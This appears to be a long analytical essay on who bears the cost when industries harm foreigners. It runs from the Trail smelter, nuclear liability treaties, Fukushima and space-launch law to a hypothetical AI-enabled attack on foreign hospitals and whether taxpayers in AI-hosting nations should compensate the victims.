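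If the company and its parent run out of money, other companies in the industry have some reason to pay before the general public. Even those that were careful profit from permission to impose the same kind of danger. Where there are too few companies to fill a fund, the Commission suggests taxing consumers of the industry's products. If the industry sold 40 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, a levy of 0.01 on each would raise 400 million a year and cover the remaining bill in ten years. Some poor households would pay more than they would under a progressive income tax, so a government might prefer to exempt a basic amount of electricity.

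The villagers shouldn't have to wait while the state works through this list. Litigation over the oil tanker *Amoco Cadiz* took 13 years. The Commission describes an American alternative, the Superfund, which uses public money to clean up pollution and then recovers the cost from the liable parties. The host state could similarly pay the 4 billion immediately and then try to recover it from the owners. Taxpayers would then be more like a loan's guarantors than its borrower. If the state later recovered 1 billion, their average share would fall from 80 to 60.

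The owners' duty to pay first is weaker when the state overruled them. If the ministry kept the plant running after its managers had asked to close it for repairs, the shareholders could fairly argue that the treasury should pay before they do. They would have a weaker case if the plant needed repairs because the company had spent years paying dividends instead of maintaining it.

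## Who paid after accidents in smelting, nuclear power and space

Governments have been settling claims over accidents in risky industries for about a century. Treaties and arbitration awards show which state was held responsible to which, but not always who finally paid.

### The smelter at Trail

The Trail smelter stands on the Columbia River in British Columbia, about seven miles north of the American border. A private company, Consolidated Mining and Smelting, owned it in the 1920s. Temby and Munton recount in *The International Joint Commission and Air Pollution* that the smelter's emissions of sulphur dioxide doubled between 1916 and 1926 to about 20,000 tons a month, and that the valley funnelled the fumes south onto farms in Washington State. The company offered the farmers compensation and looked into buying their land, as it had done on the Canadian side, but Washington law barred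 foreign owners.

Many farmers thought the offers too low, and the United States government took up their claim. The two countries referred it to the International Joint Commission, which they had created to deal with problems along the border. The commission's *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931) put all damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000 and recommended that the company pay for any later damage. The farmers had demanded $750,000, and Temby and Munton regard the commission's figure as a political compromise. The United States rejected the figure, but four years later signed a convention that required Canada to arrange payment of the same $350,000. The convention also set up a tribunal, which awarded a further $78,000 in 1938, for a total of $428,000.

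Canada's prime minister, R. B. Bennett, didn't like treating a company's fumes as his government's affair. Robbins (1934), in *The Minister in Canada (Robbins) to the Secretary of State*, forwarded a note in which Bennett accepted the $350,000 without conceding that the question was strictly an international one. According to Phillips, in *The Under Secretary of State (Phillips) to President Roosevelt*, Bennett wrote for the record that any injury had been caused by a corporation, but admitted to an American diplomat who visited him in Ottawa later that year that his government was "saddled with the problem". The tribunal went further in 1941 and held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct.

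Canadian taxpayers probably didn't pay the $350,000. Temby and Munton say that Canada forwarded it in late 1935 on behalf of the smelter's owners. Murray (1972), in *The Trail Smelter Case*, describes the sum as assessed against the corporation, whose managers offered in 1934 to pay it if nobody would bother them about their fumes again. Neither account proves this, but both suggest that the government only passed the money on. The tribunal required Canada to pay the later $78,000, but it is less clear where Canada got the money. If the whole sum came from the treasury, it cost each of about 11 million Canadians less than a cent.

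Taxpayers in Canada and the United States paid for the investigation. Canada's National Research Council supplied scientists, both governments funded years of further study, and the tribunal refused to make Canada reimburse American research costs.

By Murray's account, the company had spent almost $20 million on recovery equipment by the end of the Second World War, more than 40 times the two compensation awards combined. The equipment turned waste sulphur into fertiliser and acid, and in 1955 these by-products earned a net profit of just under $33 million. So customers eventually covered the cost of the clean-up by buying the by-products.

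The people of Northport, the nearest American town, did less well. The International Joint Commission refused to compensate them for lost trade, or their county for lost taxes, because it considered the connection with the fumes too remote. The tribunal later rejected claims for the fall in Northport's property values and for interest on the $350,000, though the American government was partly responsible for the four-year delay. Some of these losses had causes other than the fumes, since Northport's own smelter had closed in 1921 and a drought and a forest fire followed.

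The Government of Canada (2015) told an American appeals court that the settlement money had covered all the individual claims with some left over. The surplus shows only that there was enough for the kinds of losses eligible for compensation. Canada had a reason to describe the old settlement favourably, because it was trying to persuade the court to leave complaints about the smelter's fumes to the two governments.

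The border mattered to the Americans mostly because it kept them out of court. The U.S. State Department complained in 1933, in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in Canada (Boal)*, that Canadian landowners, as far as it understood, could get compensation from Canadian courts, while their American neighbours could not. J. H. Stroh, a farmer, wrote to the company in 1926, and Canada didn't send the first payment under the settlement until 1935. The Colville Tribes and Washington State later sued the present owner, Teck, in American courts over water pollution from the smelter. The Narwhal's *Teck Resources pegged with $8 million fine for toxic smelter pollution* reports that an appeals court ruled against Teck, so the bill went to the company rather than the Canadian treasury.

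### American reactors

Consolidated could easily afford $428,000, but a serious reactor accident can cost more than its operator is worth. Governments that wanted nuclear power therefore had to decide beforehand what would happen if the operator's money ran out.

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added a government guarantee to private insurance for nuclear accidents. Private insurers were willing to cover each plant for $60 million. Congress guaranteed another $500 million and capped total liability at the sum of the two, $560 million. Operators paid a low basic fee for the guarantee, $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity. The operator of a large reactor of 3 million kilowatts would therefore have paid $90,000 a year for $500 million of cover. That was a fair price only if an accident big enough to use the full amount happened less than about once in 5,600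 years of operation, and nobody in 1957 had enough experience to know whether it would.

Since 1975 Congress has replaced the public guarantee for commercial reactors with one from the industry. As the Act now stands, money comes from two layers:

1. The operator carries $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If the damage is greater, every operator in the country owes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments, wherever the accident happened.

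With about 95 reactors, the layers of insurance together provide roughly $16 billion. The second layer gives each company a reason to care how carefully the others run their plants. It also makes the rest of the industry pay before the general public does, as the International Law Commission recommends. Electricity customers probably pay for much of the insurance through their bills.

The Act still caps liability at the total of the two layers. Beyond that, Congress promises to review the accident and take whatever action it thinks necessary to compensate the public, which could mean charging the industry more, using taxes or leaving some losses uncompensated. If an accident caused $50 billion of damage, the Act would not require taxpayers to pay the last $34 billion or guarantee that victims received it.

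No American accident has come close to the cap. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The Act also covers damage that an accident in the United States causes abroad, so a Canadian farmer downwind of a plant in Michigan could claim from the same money as an American farmer. Both would face the same cap, but only the American can vote for the Congress that would decide what to do about losses above it. In 2024 Congress renewed the Act until the end of 2065.

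### The European layers

Most western European countries with reactors use a pair of treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963. The revised versions came into force in 2022. People usually describe their layers as at least €700 million from the operator, €500 million from the host state and €300 million from the member states together. The treaties set them out as running totals:

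| Damage | Who provides the money |
|---|---|
| Up to at least €700 million | The operator, through insurance or other security |
| From there to €1.2 billion | The host state |
| From €1.2 billion to €1.5 billion | All the member states jointly |

The usual figures are therefore right, but they make the host state's exposure look smaller than it is. If the operator's insurance is unavailable or falls short, the host state must also cover the shortfall in the first €700 million, so its taxpayers could have to pay €1.2 billion. A state can reduce the amount it owes beyond the operator's insurance by requiring operators to insure for more than the minimum.

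Members divide 35 per cent of the last layer according to their national income and 65 per cent according to the capacity of their reactors. A member with a fifth of the group's income and no reactors would pay at most €21 million, while one with the same income and half of all the reactor capacity would pay up to €118.5 million. This formula is close to Collins's source-tracking, since it assigns payment by both ability to pay and the creation of danger. Governments seem to have arrived at it by bargaining, which suggests that her method is at least practical between states.

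The Paris Convention forbids discrimination by nationality or residence. But the two public layers of compensation cover only damage suffered in countries that belong to the Brussels Convention, or by their nationals at sea. Ireland hasn't joined the Brussels Convention, so it could claim on the operator's layer but not on the public ones. The members can argue that they pay into a mutual scheme that Ireland could join. But Ireland has no reactors, so it faces the risk of an accident at a French reactor, for example, without posing a similar risk to France.

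Victims not covered by any scheme can do much worse. The Soviet Union had joined neither of the main nuclear liability treaties when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation abroad. West Germany and Britain compensated their own farmers, so taxpayers in the injured countries covered part of the loss.

Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that states sometimes act as reinsurers of last resort for accidents on this scale. Tran considers the justification for this public cover unresolved when a private technology doesn't clearly provide a public good. Reactors arguably do provide one, because they generate low-carbon power. It is less clear that this benefits people across the border enough for them to accept a cap on their claims.

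### Fukushima

A 1961 Japanese law made reactor operators liable without limit and without proof of fault, but required them to hold only limited security, which by 2011 was 120 billion yen for a large plant. If an operator needed help with a larger bill, the government would provide it with parliament's approval. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and the bill soon reached trillions of yen.

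The government chose not to let TEPCO go bankrupt. Instead it created a public corporation, gave it government bonds to cash as money was needed, and had it pass the money to TEPCO to pay the victims. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators repay the corporation through yearly contributions, and the corporation repays the treasury. In December 2023 the government put the total cost at 23.4 trillion yen, about 190,000 yen for every resident of Japan:

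| Cost | Trillion yen | Who is meant to pay in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 9.2 | TEPCO, other nuclear operators and electricity customers |
| Cleaning contaminated land | 4.0 | The state, from profits on its TEPCO shares |
| Storing contaminated soil | 2.2 | The state, from its energy budget |
| Dismantling the reactors | 8.0 | TEPCO |

On paper, TEPCO and the other power companies pay most of this. But operators can count their ordinary contributions as a cost when they set regulated electricity prices, so customers pay part of them. In 2020 the government also began collecting 2.4 trillion yen over 40 years through the fees for using the electricity grid, on the theory that operators should have saved this money before the accident and that past customers had enjoyed power that was too cheap. A typical household pays only about 18 yen a month, but the charge also falls on people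 who were children in 2011 or have since switched to suppliers with no nuclear plants. Past customers are the right people to charge, but the grid fee can't reach all of them because many have died or moved.

Taxpayers also pay the interest on the money the treasury advanced, because TEPCO and the other operators repay only the principal. If 10 trillion yen were outstanding and the government borrowed at 1 per cent, that would cost 100 billion yen a year. Taxpayers also bear the risk in the plan for cleaning the land, which optimistically relies on a profit of 4 trillion yen from selling TEPCO shares. The state bought the shares for 1 trillion yen in 2012, so it must sell them for five times what it paid. If it got only 2 trillion, someone would have to find the other 3 trillion.

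TEPCO's old shareholders lost most of their money but kept their shares, and the banks that had lent to the company avoided the losses a bankruptcy would have caused. Under the usual order of payment, the government would have taken more from both before turning to the grid fee. The government replied that a bankrupt TEPCO might have stopped paying the victims and could have struggled to supply Tokyo with electricity.

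Fault had almost no effect on who paid. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, far more than they had, but a higher court reversed the order in 2025. Japan's Supreme Court held the same year as the first ruling that the state did not owe evacuees damages for failing to make TEPCO prepare for the tsunami, because the measures it could have ordered would probably not have prevented the accident. Japanese taxpayers have therefore supported a vast compensation scheme for harm that, according to the court, their state was not liable for. Even so, many evacuees had to spend years suing TEPCO before the official compensation guidelines were raised to match what courts were awarding.

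The 2011 Fukushima accident showed little about how Japan would treat victims abroad, because the wind carried most of the fallout over the Pacific. Japan belonged to no nuclear liability treaty at the time. It has since joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which reserves half of its international fund for victims outside the country where the accident happened.

### Rockets and satellites

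A state has more responsibility for a private rocket than for a private reactor. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to allow only states to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 compromised by allowing companies to operate there if a state authorises and supervises them and takes international responsibility for what they do. This is an exception to the usual rule that a company's conduct doesn't count as its state's.

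Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if the state was not at fault, and there is no upper limit. A launching state is one that launches an object, arranges for its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. For damage in orbit, where everyone present has accepted some danger, the state pays only if it or the people it answers for were at fault. If a launch involves two states, the victim's government can claim the full sum from either.

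The best-known claim concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet state satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, which broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up, claimed 6 million and in 1981 accepted 3 million. Canadian taxpayers thus bore about 11 million of the cost, although the applicable treaty provided for full compensation.

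When the launch is private, national law decides how much of the bill stays with taxpayers. The United States has used three layers since 1988:

1. The company insures against the largest loss that regulators consider reasonably likely, up to a maximum of $500 million.
2. The government covers claims above the insurance, if Congress votes the money, up to a limit that inflation has raised to well over $3 billion.
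3. The company is liable for anything beyond that.

Companies pay no premium for the second layer, though this subsidy may be small. Regulators normally set the amount of insurance so that the chance of a larger loss to outsiders is no more than 1 in 10 million for each launch. Even if every such accident cost the government $4 billion, the average cost would be at most $400 a launch. That figure relies on the regulators' estimates, which are based on limited evidence because the industry launches new designs every few years.

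Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986, by contrast, made operators reimburse the government for any claim, without limit. Companies complained that nobody could insure an unlimited debt, and a 2015 change in the law allowed the government to cap what they owe, usually at €60 million. Under that cap, if a British satellite did €200 million of damage abroad, taxpayers would pay €140 million, or about €4 each.

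These limits apply only to what the company owes. The state's liability to foreign victims remains unlimited, so the public that chose to protect the company bears the cost of doing so. Price-Anderson's reactor cap, by contrast, leaves some of that cost with the victims.

The Liability Convention gives foreigners an advantage over the launching state's own nationals, who must rely on domestic law because the convention doesn't cover damage to them. In 2024 a piece of discarded equipment from the International Space Station fell through the roof of a family's house in Florida. Their lawyers pointed out that if it had hit a house in another country, the United States would have had to pay whether or not it had been negligent.

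### What citizens had agreed to

The American reactor and launch schemes come closest to giving citizens fair notice. Congress published the amounts, and its elected members had to vote again at each renewal. Anyone who opposed public cover had repeated chances to say so, which answers Zellentin's worry about rules made after the accident. A renewal that lasts until 2065 gives much less chance to object, since many of the people who may have to pay under it can't yet vote. Japanese citizens knew only that their government might help an operator in trouble. The grid fee, which nobody had mentioned before 2011, looks much more like a retrospective tax.

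Notice to citizens does nothing for foreigners, who had no vote on Price-Anderson's cap or, in Ireland's case, on the Brussels layers.

Governments have found it harder to charge companies for public cover than to provide it. American reactor operators paid a token fee until the industry began to insure itself, American launch companies pay nothing, and Britain has moved from requiring companies to reimburse the government in full towards capping what they owe. In each case the government wanted the industry to grow. That may be a good reason for a subsidy, but it means that citizens are supporting the industry as well as compensating its victims. A taxpayer could accept a duty to compensate victims but reject a duty to support the industry, and charging companies a premium in advance would separate the two.

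Governments also paid foreigners for reasons that had little to do with fairness. Murray recounts that Bennett acted on the Trail dispute after Roosevelt warned him in 1934 that it could seriously harm relations between their countries. The Soviet Union faced no comparable pressure from Swedish reindeer herders after Chernobyl. If justice were judged by what governments do in practice, the herders would have had a weaker claim than the Northport farmers merely because their government had less influence over the state that harmed them.

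## Should taxpayers of AI-hosting nations compensate foreigners?

Treaties settle who pays when a nuclear reactor or a satellite harms people abroad, but no similar treaty covers harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) company's product. Suppose criminals use an American company's AI model to shut down hospital and bank computers in several other countries. The damage is $100 billion, and the company and its insurers pay $40 billion. If the United States paid the remaining $60 billion and split it equally among about 150 million taxpayers, each would owe $400.

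The argument for charging them has four premises:

1. Some AI companies expose people abroad to a serious risk.
2. The host state permits or promotes this, although it could restrain the companies.
3. A state that does so owes foreign victims whatever the companies can't pay.
4. A state may fairly charge its citizens for what it owes.

Writers on AI liability and philosophers of national responsibility seem to have made little use of each other's work. Tran discusses compensation for cross-border AI harms at length without using any theory of national responsibility, while Miller, Stilz and Pasternak wrote about wars, pollution and historic wrongs. These three did not discuss AI, and they might not accept the results of applying their theories to it.

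### Whose company and what danger

Taxpayers will never have to pay for most harm from AI. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, because the chatbot had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. OpenAI could have paid such a claim itself. Only much larger harm would leave a residual bill, and nobody knows how likely that is. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that many researchers are worried, but it doesn't give insurers a probability to work with.

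But the first premise requires only a serious risk, and the American government has already acted on one. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities, which started the process that led to a presidential order in June.

In the imagined attack, criminals do the damage and the company only supplies the model. If the company sold a capable hacking tool with weak safeguards, it is like a shop that leaves dynamite on an open shelf. The company might compare itself to Steinhoff's protester Bob, who owes nothing when Klansmen respond to his march with murder, but Bob didn't give the Klansmen a weapon. If the company took every precaution known to experts, it is closer to Bob, and the best reason to make it pay is that whoever profits from a risk should cover the losses.

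It can also be hard to tell which country is the host state. Tran imagines a firm in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open-source model from an American company such as Meta, and the chatbot gives people wrong advice. The nuclear treaties avoid such disputes by making only the reactor's operator liable. If an AI treaty also made only one company liable, the choice of company would determine which country's taxpayers cover any damages it can't pay. If the treaty chose the chatbot firm, and the firm was small, taxpayers in its own country would have to cover the rest. If it chose Meta, the company could probably pay in full, and American taxpayers would cover any shortfall.

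### What Washington can control

A taxpayer who says "we didn't control it" may mean that her government could not control the company, which would be a defence of the state, or that she could not control her government, which is a defence only of herself.

After the summer of 2026, it is hard to argue that the American government is powerless over AI companies. On 2 June, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order specified that nothing in that section authorised compulsory licensing.

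Ten days later the government applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to block foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

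Also in June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system in practice, whatever the order said. His later article on the legal website Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), points out that the administration had still not published its framework by October, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether companies could still share their models with foreign governments.

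A government that can take a product away from users everywhere within a day has considerable control, but its legal authority to do so is less certain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog expresses doubt that the export rules cover what the government did. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The International Court of Justice expects states to take measures within their power, and one could argue that an unlawful measure isn't within a state's power. That argument would help the American government only temporarily, because Congress could pass a law authorizing the measure.

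A state also has less control over a model once it leaves the company's computers. The government could make Anthropic switch off Fable because customers reach it over the internet. But if a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no order can recall the copies. A state can prevent harm from such a model only by acting before publication, so the state's failure to test it matters more.

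Due diligence requires settled rules as well as power over companies. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described American policy in June as a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome of the dispute a fragile truce. A government that can stop one company's model but has no settled way of deciding which models to stop could still fail to exercise due diligence.

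Early access affects whether the government can later claim ignorance. If its experts had 30 days with a model and found that it could break into hospital systems, but officials let the company release it anyway, the government would have knowingly left foreign hospitals exposed. If the tests were thorough and found nothing, it probably took reasonable care. But the order's classified tests measure only hacking ability, so they wouldn't show officials whether a model gives patients bad advice.

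The export controls kept foreigners from using the models, but if the company had found a way to keep serving Americans, an American criminal could still have used the models to attack hospitals abroad. If the secret framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, those governments won't be able to test the models themselves. Their people would then depend on American officials much as the villagers near the plant depend on the host state's inspectors, which would strengthen the case for making the United States pay when its officials are careless.

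### From regulation to compensation

The third premise needs a reason why permitting or promoting AI makes a state liable. The International Law Commission's rules on cross-border danger cover activities with physical consequences, so an attack on computers may fall outside them. Druzin and colleagues instead argue that the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm, is a general principle of international law. They combine it with the human right to life, which can require states to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. They conclude that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is.

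Lawyers still disagree about what the precautionary principle requires, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. Under human rights treaties, a state has obligations mainly to people under its jurisdiction, which normally excludes a patient in a foreign hospital. Precaution can also be a reason both for and against slowing AI, if slowing it delays medical treatments that would save lives. But it seems reasonable that a government shouldn't wait for proof before acting on a danger that could kill everyone.

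Even if this duty exists, a state that breaches it does not necessarily owe compensation. A state that failed to regulate AI could be in breach before anyone came to harm, and the remedy would be to start regulating. If the harm were extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. The duty is more relevant to compensation after a smaller disaster, such as the attack on the hospitals. A state that had passed no safety rules could hardly claim to have taken care. The victims would still have to show that rules would probably have prevented the attack, which might be hard if the criminals could have used another country's model.

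The American government has promoted the AI industry as well as permitting it. The June order credits the administration with cutting constraints on AI developers and makes encouraging innovation a national policy. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a means of attack. The government therefore can't say that it encouraged the industry without knowing of the danger. If cutting the constraints saved companies the cost of tests that would have stopped the attack, the state's role is much like that of the host state that skipped inspections.

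Tran doubts that AI is enough of a public good to justify public cover, and also warns that a public scheme could leave the profits with shareholders while taxpayers took the losses. This might make companies less careful and encourage countries to compete by weakening their rules. Tran finds that far fewer scholars support fully state-funded schemes, except where a government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. The examples are partnerships between governments and companies, AI systems that a state itself deploys, and regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets firms test new products under supervision.

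The United States comes fairly close to this exception. Its government helps choose who gets early access to powerful models, wants its own agencies to use them, and buys AI services for classified military systems. This involvement is a strong reason to make the state pay if a model it chose to deploy causes the harm, but a weaker one if the harm comes from an ordinary subscription that the government knew nothing about.

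Tran's worry is also mainly about promising public money in advance. Once the attack has happened and the company is bankrupt, refusing to use public money would not recover the old profits, and it would leave the hospitals $60 billion short. The government could reduce the unfairness beforehand by charging companies for any public guarantee. If the chance of having to pay the $60 billion were 1 per cent a year, a fair premium would be $600 million a year. If the government charged nothing, taxpayers would be paying $4 a year each on the companies' behalf.

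### What American voters can control

If the United States owes the $60 billion, a taxpayer can still object that she had no say in how her government dealt with AI. That objection is weaker since the elections of November 2026, in which AI was a campaign issue. In September, MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reported that campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on advertisements that mentioned data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voter anger about data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress.

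*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from groups that wanted tighter rules or opposed the industry. But Hashim, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests. Both could be right, because a lifelong Democrat might truthfully call AI a major factor even though she would have voted for her party anyway.

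The poll also combined AI with data centres, which people often oppose because of their electricity bills or the noise. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, but those ballots included no question about testing models or compensating foreigners. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned temporary bans might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American capacity. Bans on that scale might slow the industry, but a town that keeps out a data centre has no control over the abilities and safeguards that determine whether a model helps criminals attack a foreign hospital.

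Under Miller's cooperative practice model, members share responsibility for a decision only if they had a fair chance to influence it. American voters could choose between candidates with different views on AI and hear them debate it, which most voters could not do for a single chemical plant. They had much less chance to influence the framework for testing models, because the administration kept it secret. Miller's theory would therefore more readily support charging them for a publicly debated decision to leave AI lightly regulated than for a secret decision to approve a particular model.

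Secrecy matters less on Stilz's account, because citizens can be liable for decisions they didn't know about if the government acted for the public. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's because his family had invested in the rival. If that happened, and the rival's model then helped criminals attack the hospitals, the president would be like the guardian who gambles with her ward's money, and taxpayers wouldn't be liable on Stilz's theory. They would be liable if an honest official had approved the model because he misread the test results.

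Pasternak would ask whether the secret was deep or shallow. Americans know that their government tests AI models for hacking ability, so the details are probably a shallow secret. A private deal to ignore a failed test would be a deep one, because citizens would not know it existed. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration generally prefers to govern through broad executive discretion. If so, citizens will struggle to tell which kind of secret they are paying for.

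Citizens' control may soon grow. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires companies to test their most powerful models and get approval to release them. Making developers liable without proof of fault might also be possible. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, notes that President Trump can veto any such law, and Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

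The date of an attack could therefore affect how much taxpayers owe. If criminals use a model released in July 2026, voters can say that they had not yet had an election in which AI was prominent. If Congress openly rejects stricter liability in 2027 and voters re-elect the members who opposed it, that excuse will be much weaker by 2029. A voter who supported stricter rules and lost could still complain that, like Miller's dissenting employees, she did what she could, but Miller would make her pay.

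### Paying before anyone is hurt

Compensation after a disaster works only if the country responsible can afford it. If American AI did $10 trillion of damage abroad, the bill would be about $67,000 per taxpayer, which most could never pay. If the chance of this were 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected damage would be $10 billion a year, or about $67 per taxpayer, which Americans could afford.

If the United States paid that $10 billion every year to the nearly 8 billion people it put at risk, each would receive about $1.27, and bank fees might consume most of that. Paying governments would be more useful. A country of 50 million people would get about $63 million a year, which could buy better defences for its hospitals. It would need to spend the money before the attack, so the payment would be more a contribution to safety than compensation.

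Payments for exposure also fit awkwardly with the arguments for charging citizens. In Miller's theory people are responsible for results. If no attack comes, the danger foreigners lived with could still count as a result, especially if they spent money to protect themselves. Stilz's theory applies more easily, since it covers decisions about which risks to allow. But in her theory citizens authorise their state to settle such questions among themselves, and foreigners never agreed to sell their safety for $1.27. Paying them wouldn't make it acceptable to release a model that a few cheap precautions would have made safe.

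It would be better to make the companies set money aside. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted governments to force AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance, and Tran also thinks layered insurance is worth considering. American reactor operators share the cost of a large accident. AI developers could do the same, but there are far fewer developers than reactor operators. If six companies split a $15 billion bill, each would owe $2.5 billion, and a disaster that ruined one might hurt the others' business at the same time. But each company would have a strong reason to complain if a rival was careless.

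Compulsory insurance is of little use if nobody will sell it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, raises the concern that the lack of cover is slowing the use of AI. Missing cover could also increase taxpayers' bills. If insurers excluded AI and so did not supply $10 billion of the $40 billion, the residual bill would rise to $70 billion, or about $467 per taxpayer.

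Researchers also disagree about whether insurance would make AI safer. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that insurers are unlikely to price their policies to encourage companies to reduce the danger. A post on the blog of the legal research group LawAI disagrees, and CSIS calls insurance one of the most effective safety regulators the United States has. Schwarcz and Wolff seem more likely to be right about rare disasters, at least for now, because an insurer can't give a discount for halving a risk that it can't estimate. But insurers will soon have plenty of claims to learn from for common chatbot mistakes.

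AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes using catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to cover disasters. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays the investors a regular fee. If a specified kind of disaster happens, the entity releases some or all of the money to fund payouts, and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise they eventually get their money back. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence.

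Suppose a company arranged $5 billion of these bonds and paid investors 6 per cent a year for taking the risk. This would cost it $300 million a year, but the $5 billion would be available even if the company went bankrupt. How the bonds defined a disaster would matter a great deal to foreigners, since a bond that paid out only for damage in the United States would pay the hospitals nothing. Bonds also couldn't cover the largest losses. Covering $10 trillion would take 2,000 bond issues of this size, and investors might not want them at any price.

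*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a public scheme, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, to cover losses above the limit. Part of the case for it is that voters would press a government to rescue an important industry or its own injured citizens whatever it had said beforehand, so it might as well collect premiums in advance. Foreign victims cannot vote, however, so a government's threat never to help them is believable. A public scheme would protect them only if the law named them as beneficiaries.

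### A levy or a tax

A levy on AI companies could raise money from their foreign customers as well as from Americans. Suppose the companies sold $200 billion of services a year, 40 per cent of it to customers abroad. A 2 per cent levy would raise $4 billion a year, enough to cover the $60 billion in 15 years. If the companies passed the whole levy on in their prices, foreign customers would pay $1.6 billion of it each year. General taxation would leave those customers out and would charge Americans who never used AI.

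The levy would fall on careful companies as well as careless ones, unless regulators could set a rate for each according to how risky its models were. It would also miss a company that gave its models away. A government could instead base the charge on the computing power a company used in training, but a large model isn't always more dangerous than a small one. An income tax would take little from people with low incomes, and it would still bring in money if the disaster destroyed the AI industry. The government could build up a fund from the levy before any disaster, and use income tax only for what the fund couldn't cover.

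The benefits foreigners get from AI complicate the claim that Americans owe them compensation. The villagers near the plant got nothing from it, whereas a foreign hospital might use an American model to read X-rays before criminals use the same model to shut the hospital down. But the hospital has already paid for its subscription, and buying a car doesn't oblige the buyer to forgive the manufacturer for a crash. The benefits matter more for deciding how countries should share the cost of a common fund. A country that profits from AI but makes none could fairly contribute, as long as its poorest people, who may never have used a chatbot, don't have to pay.

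American AI also endangers Americans. The same criminals might attack hospitals in Ohio, and a patient there could lose $5,000 and then receive a bill for $400 to help patients in France. It would be harsh to collect the $400 before she had recovered her own loss. A fund could pay her $5,000 as a victim and later charge her the usual share as a taxpayer. But the danger to her doesn't cancel the French patients' claim, because they faced the same danger and, unlike her, couldn't vote for the government that allowed it.

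Shared danger weakens the argument from incentives. Huseby would charge citizens partly to make them control their state, but people who fear for their own hospitals already have a reason to do that. Charging them for foreign losses adds the most incentive when a government can protect its own people and leave foreigners exposed, for example by warning only domestic hospitals early about a model's abilities. The June order directs officials to help American hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools, including powerful models where appropriate. This is sensible, but it would leave hospitals abroad easier targets by comparison.

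### Chinese taxpayers

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also make powerful models. Suppose criminals used one of these for the attack, with the same residual bill of $60 billion. The Chinese government could hardly claim that it had no control over AI. It can veto the AI products its citizens use and restrict their output, according to the James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank. That power mostly covers speech inside China, so it doesn't show that officials check whether a model is dangerous to foreigners. But a state with that much authority over its companies could presumably require such checks.

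Chinese citizens have very little control over their government, so the two senses of "we didn't control it" come apart. The state's defence is weak, perhaps weaker than the American one, while the taxpayer's is very strong. The main arguments for charging taxpayers therefore give different results in the two countries:

| Reason to charge taxpayers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A fair say in decisions (Miller) | Applies, though each voter has little influence | Does not apply |
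| Democratic authorisation (Stilz) | Applies to decisions made in good faith | Does not apply |
| Willing participation (Pasternak) | Probably applies to most citizens | Too uncertain to justify an equal charge |
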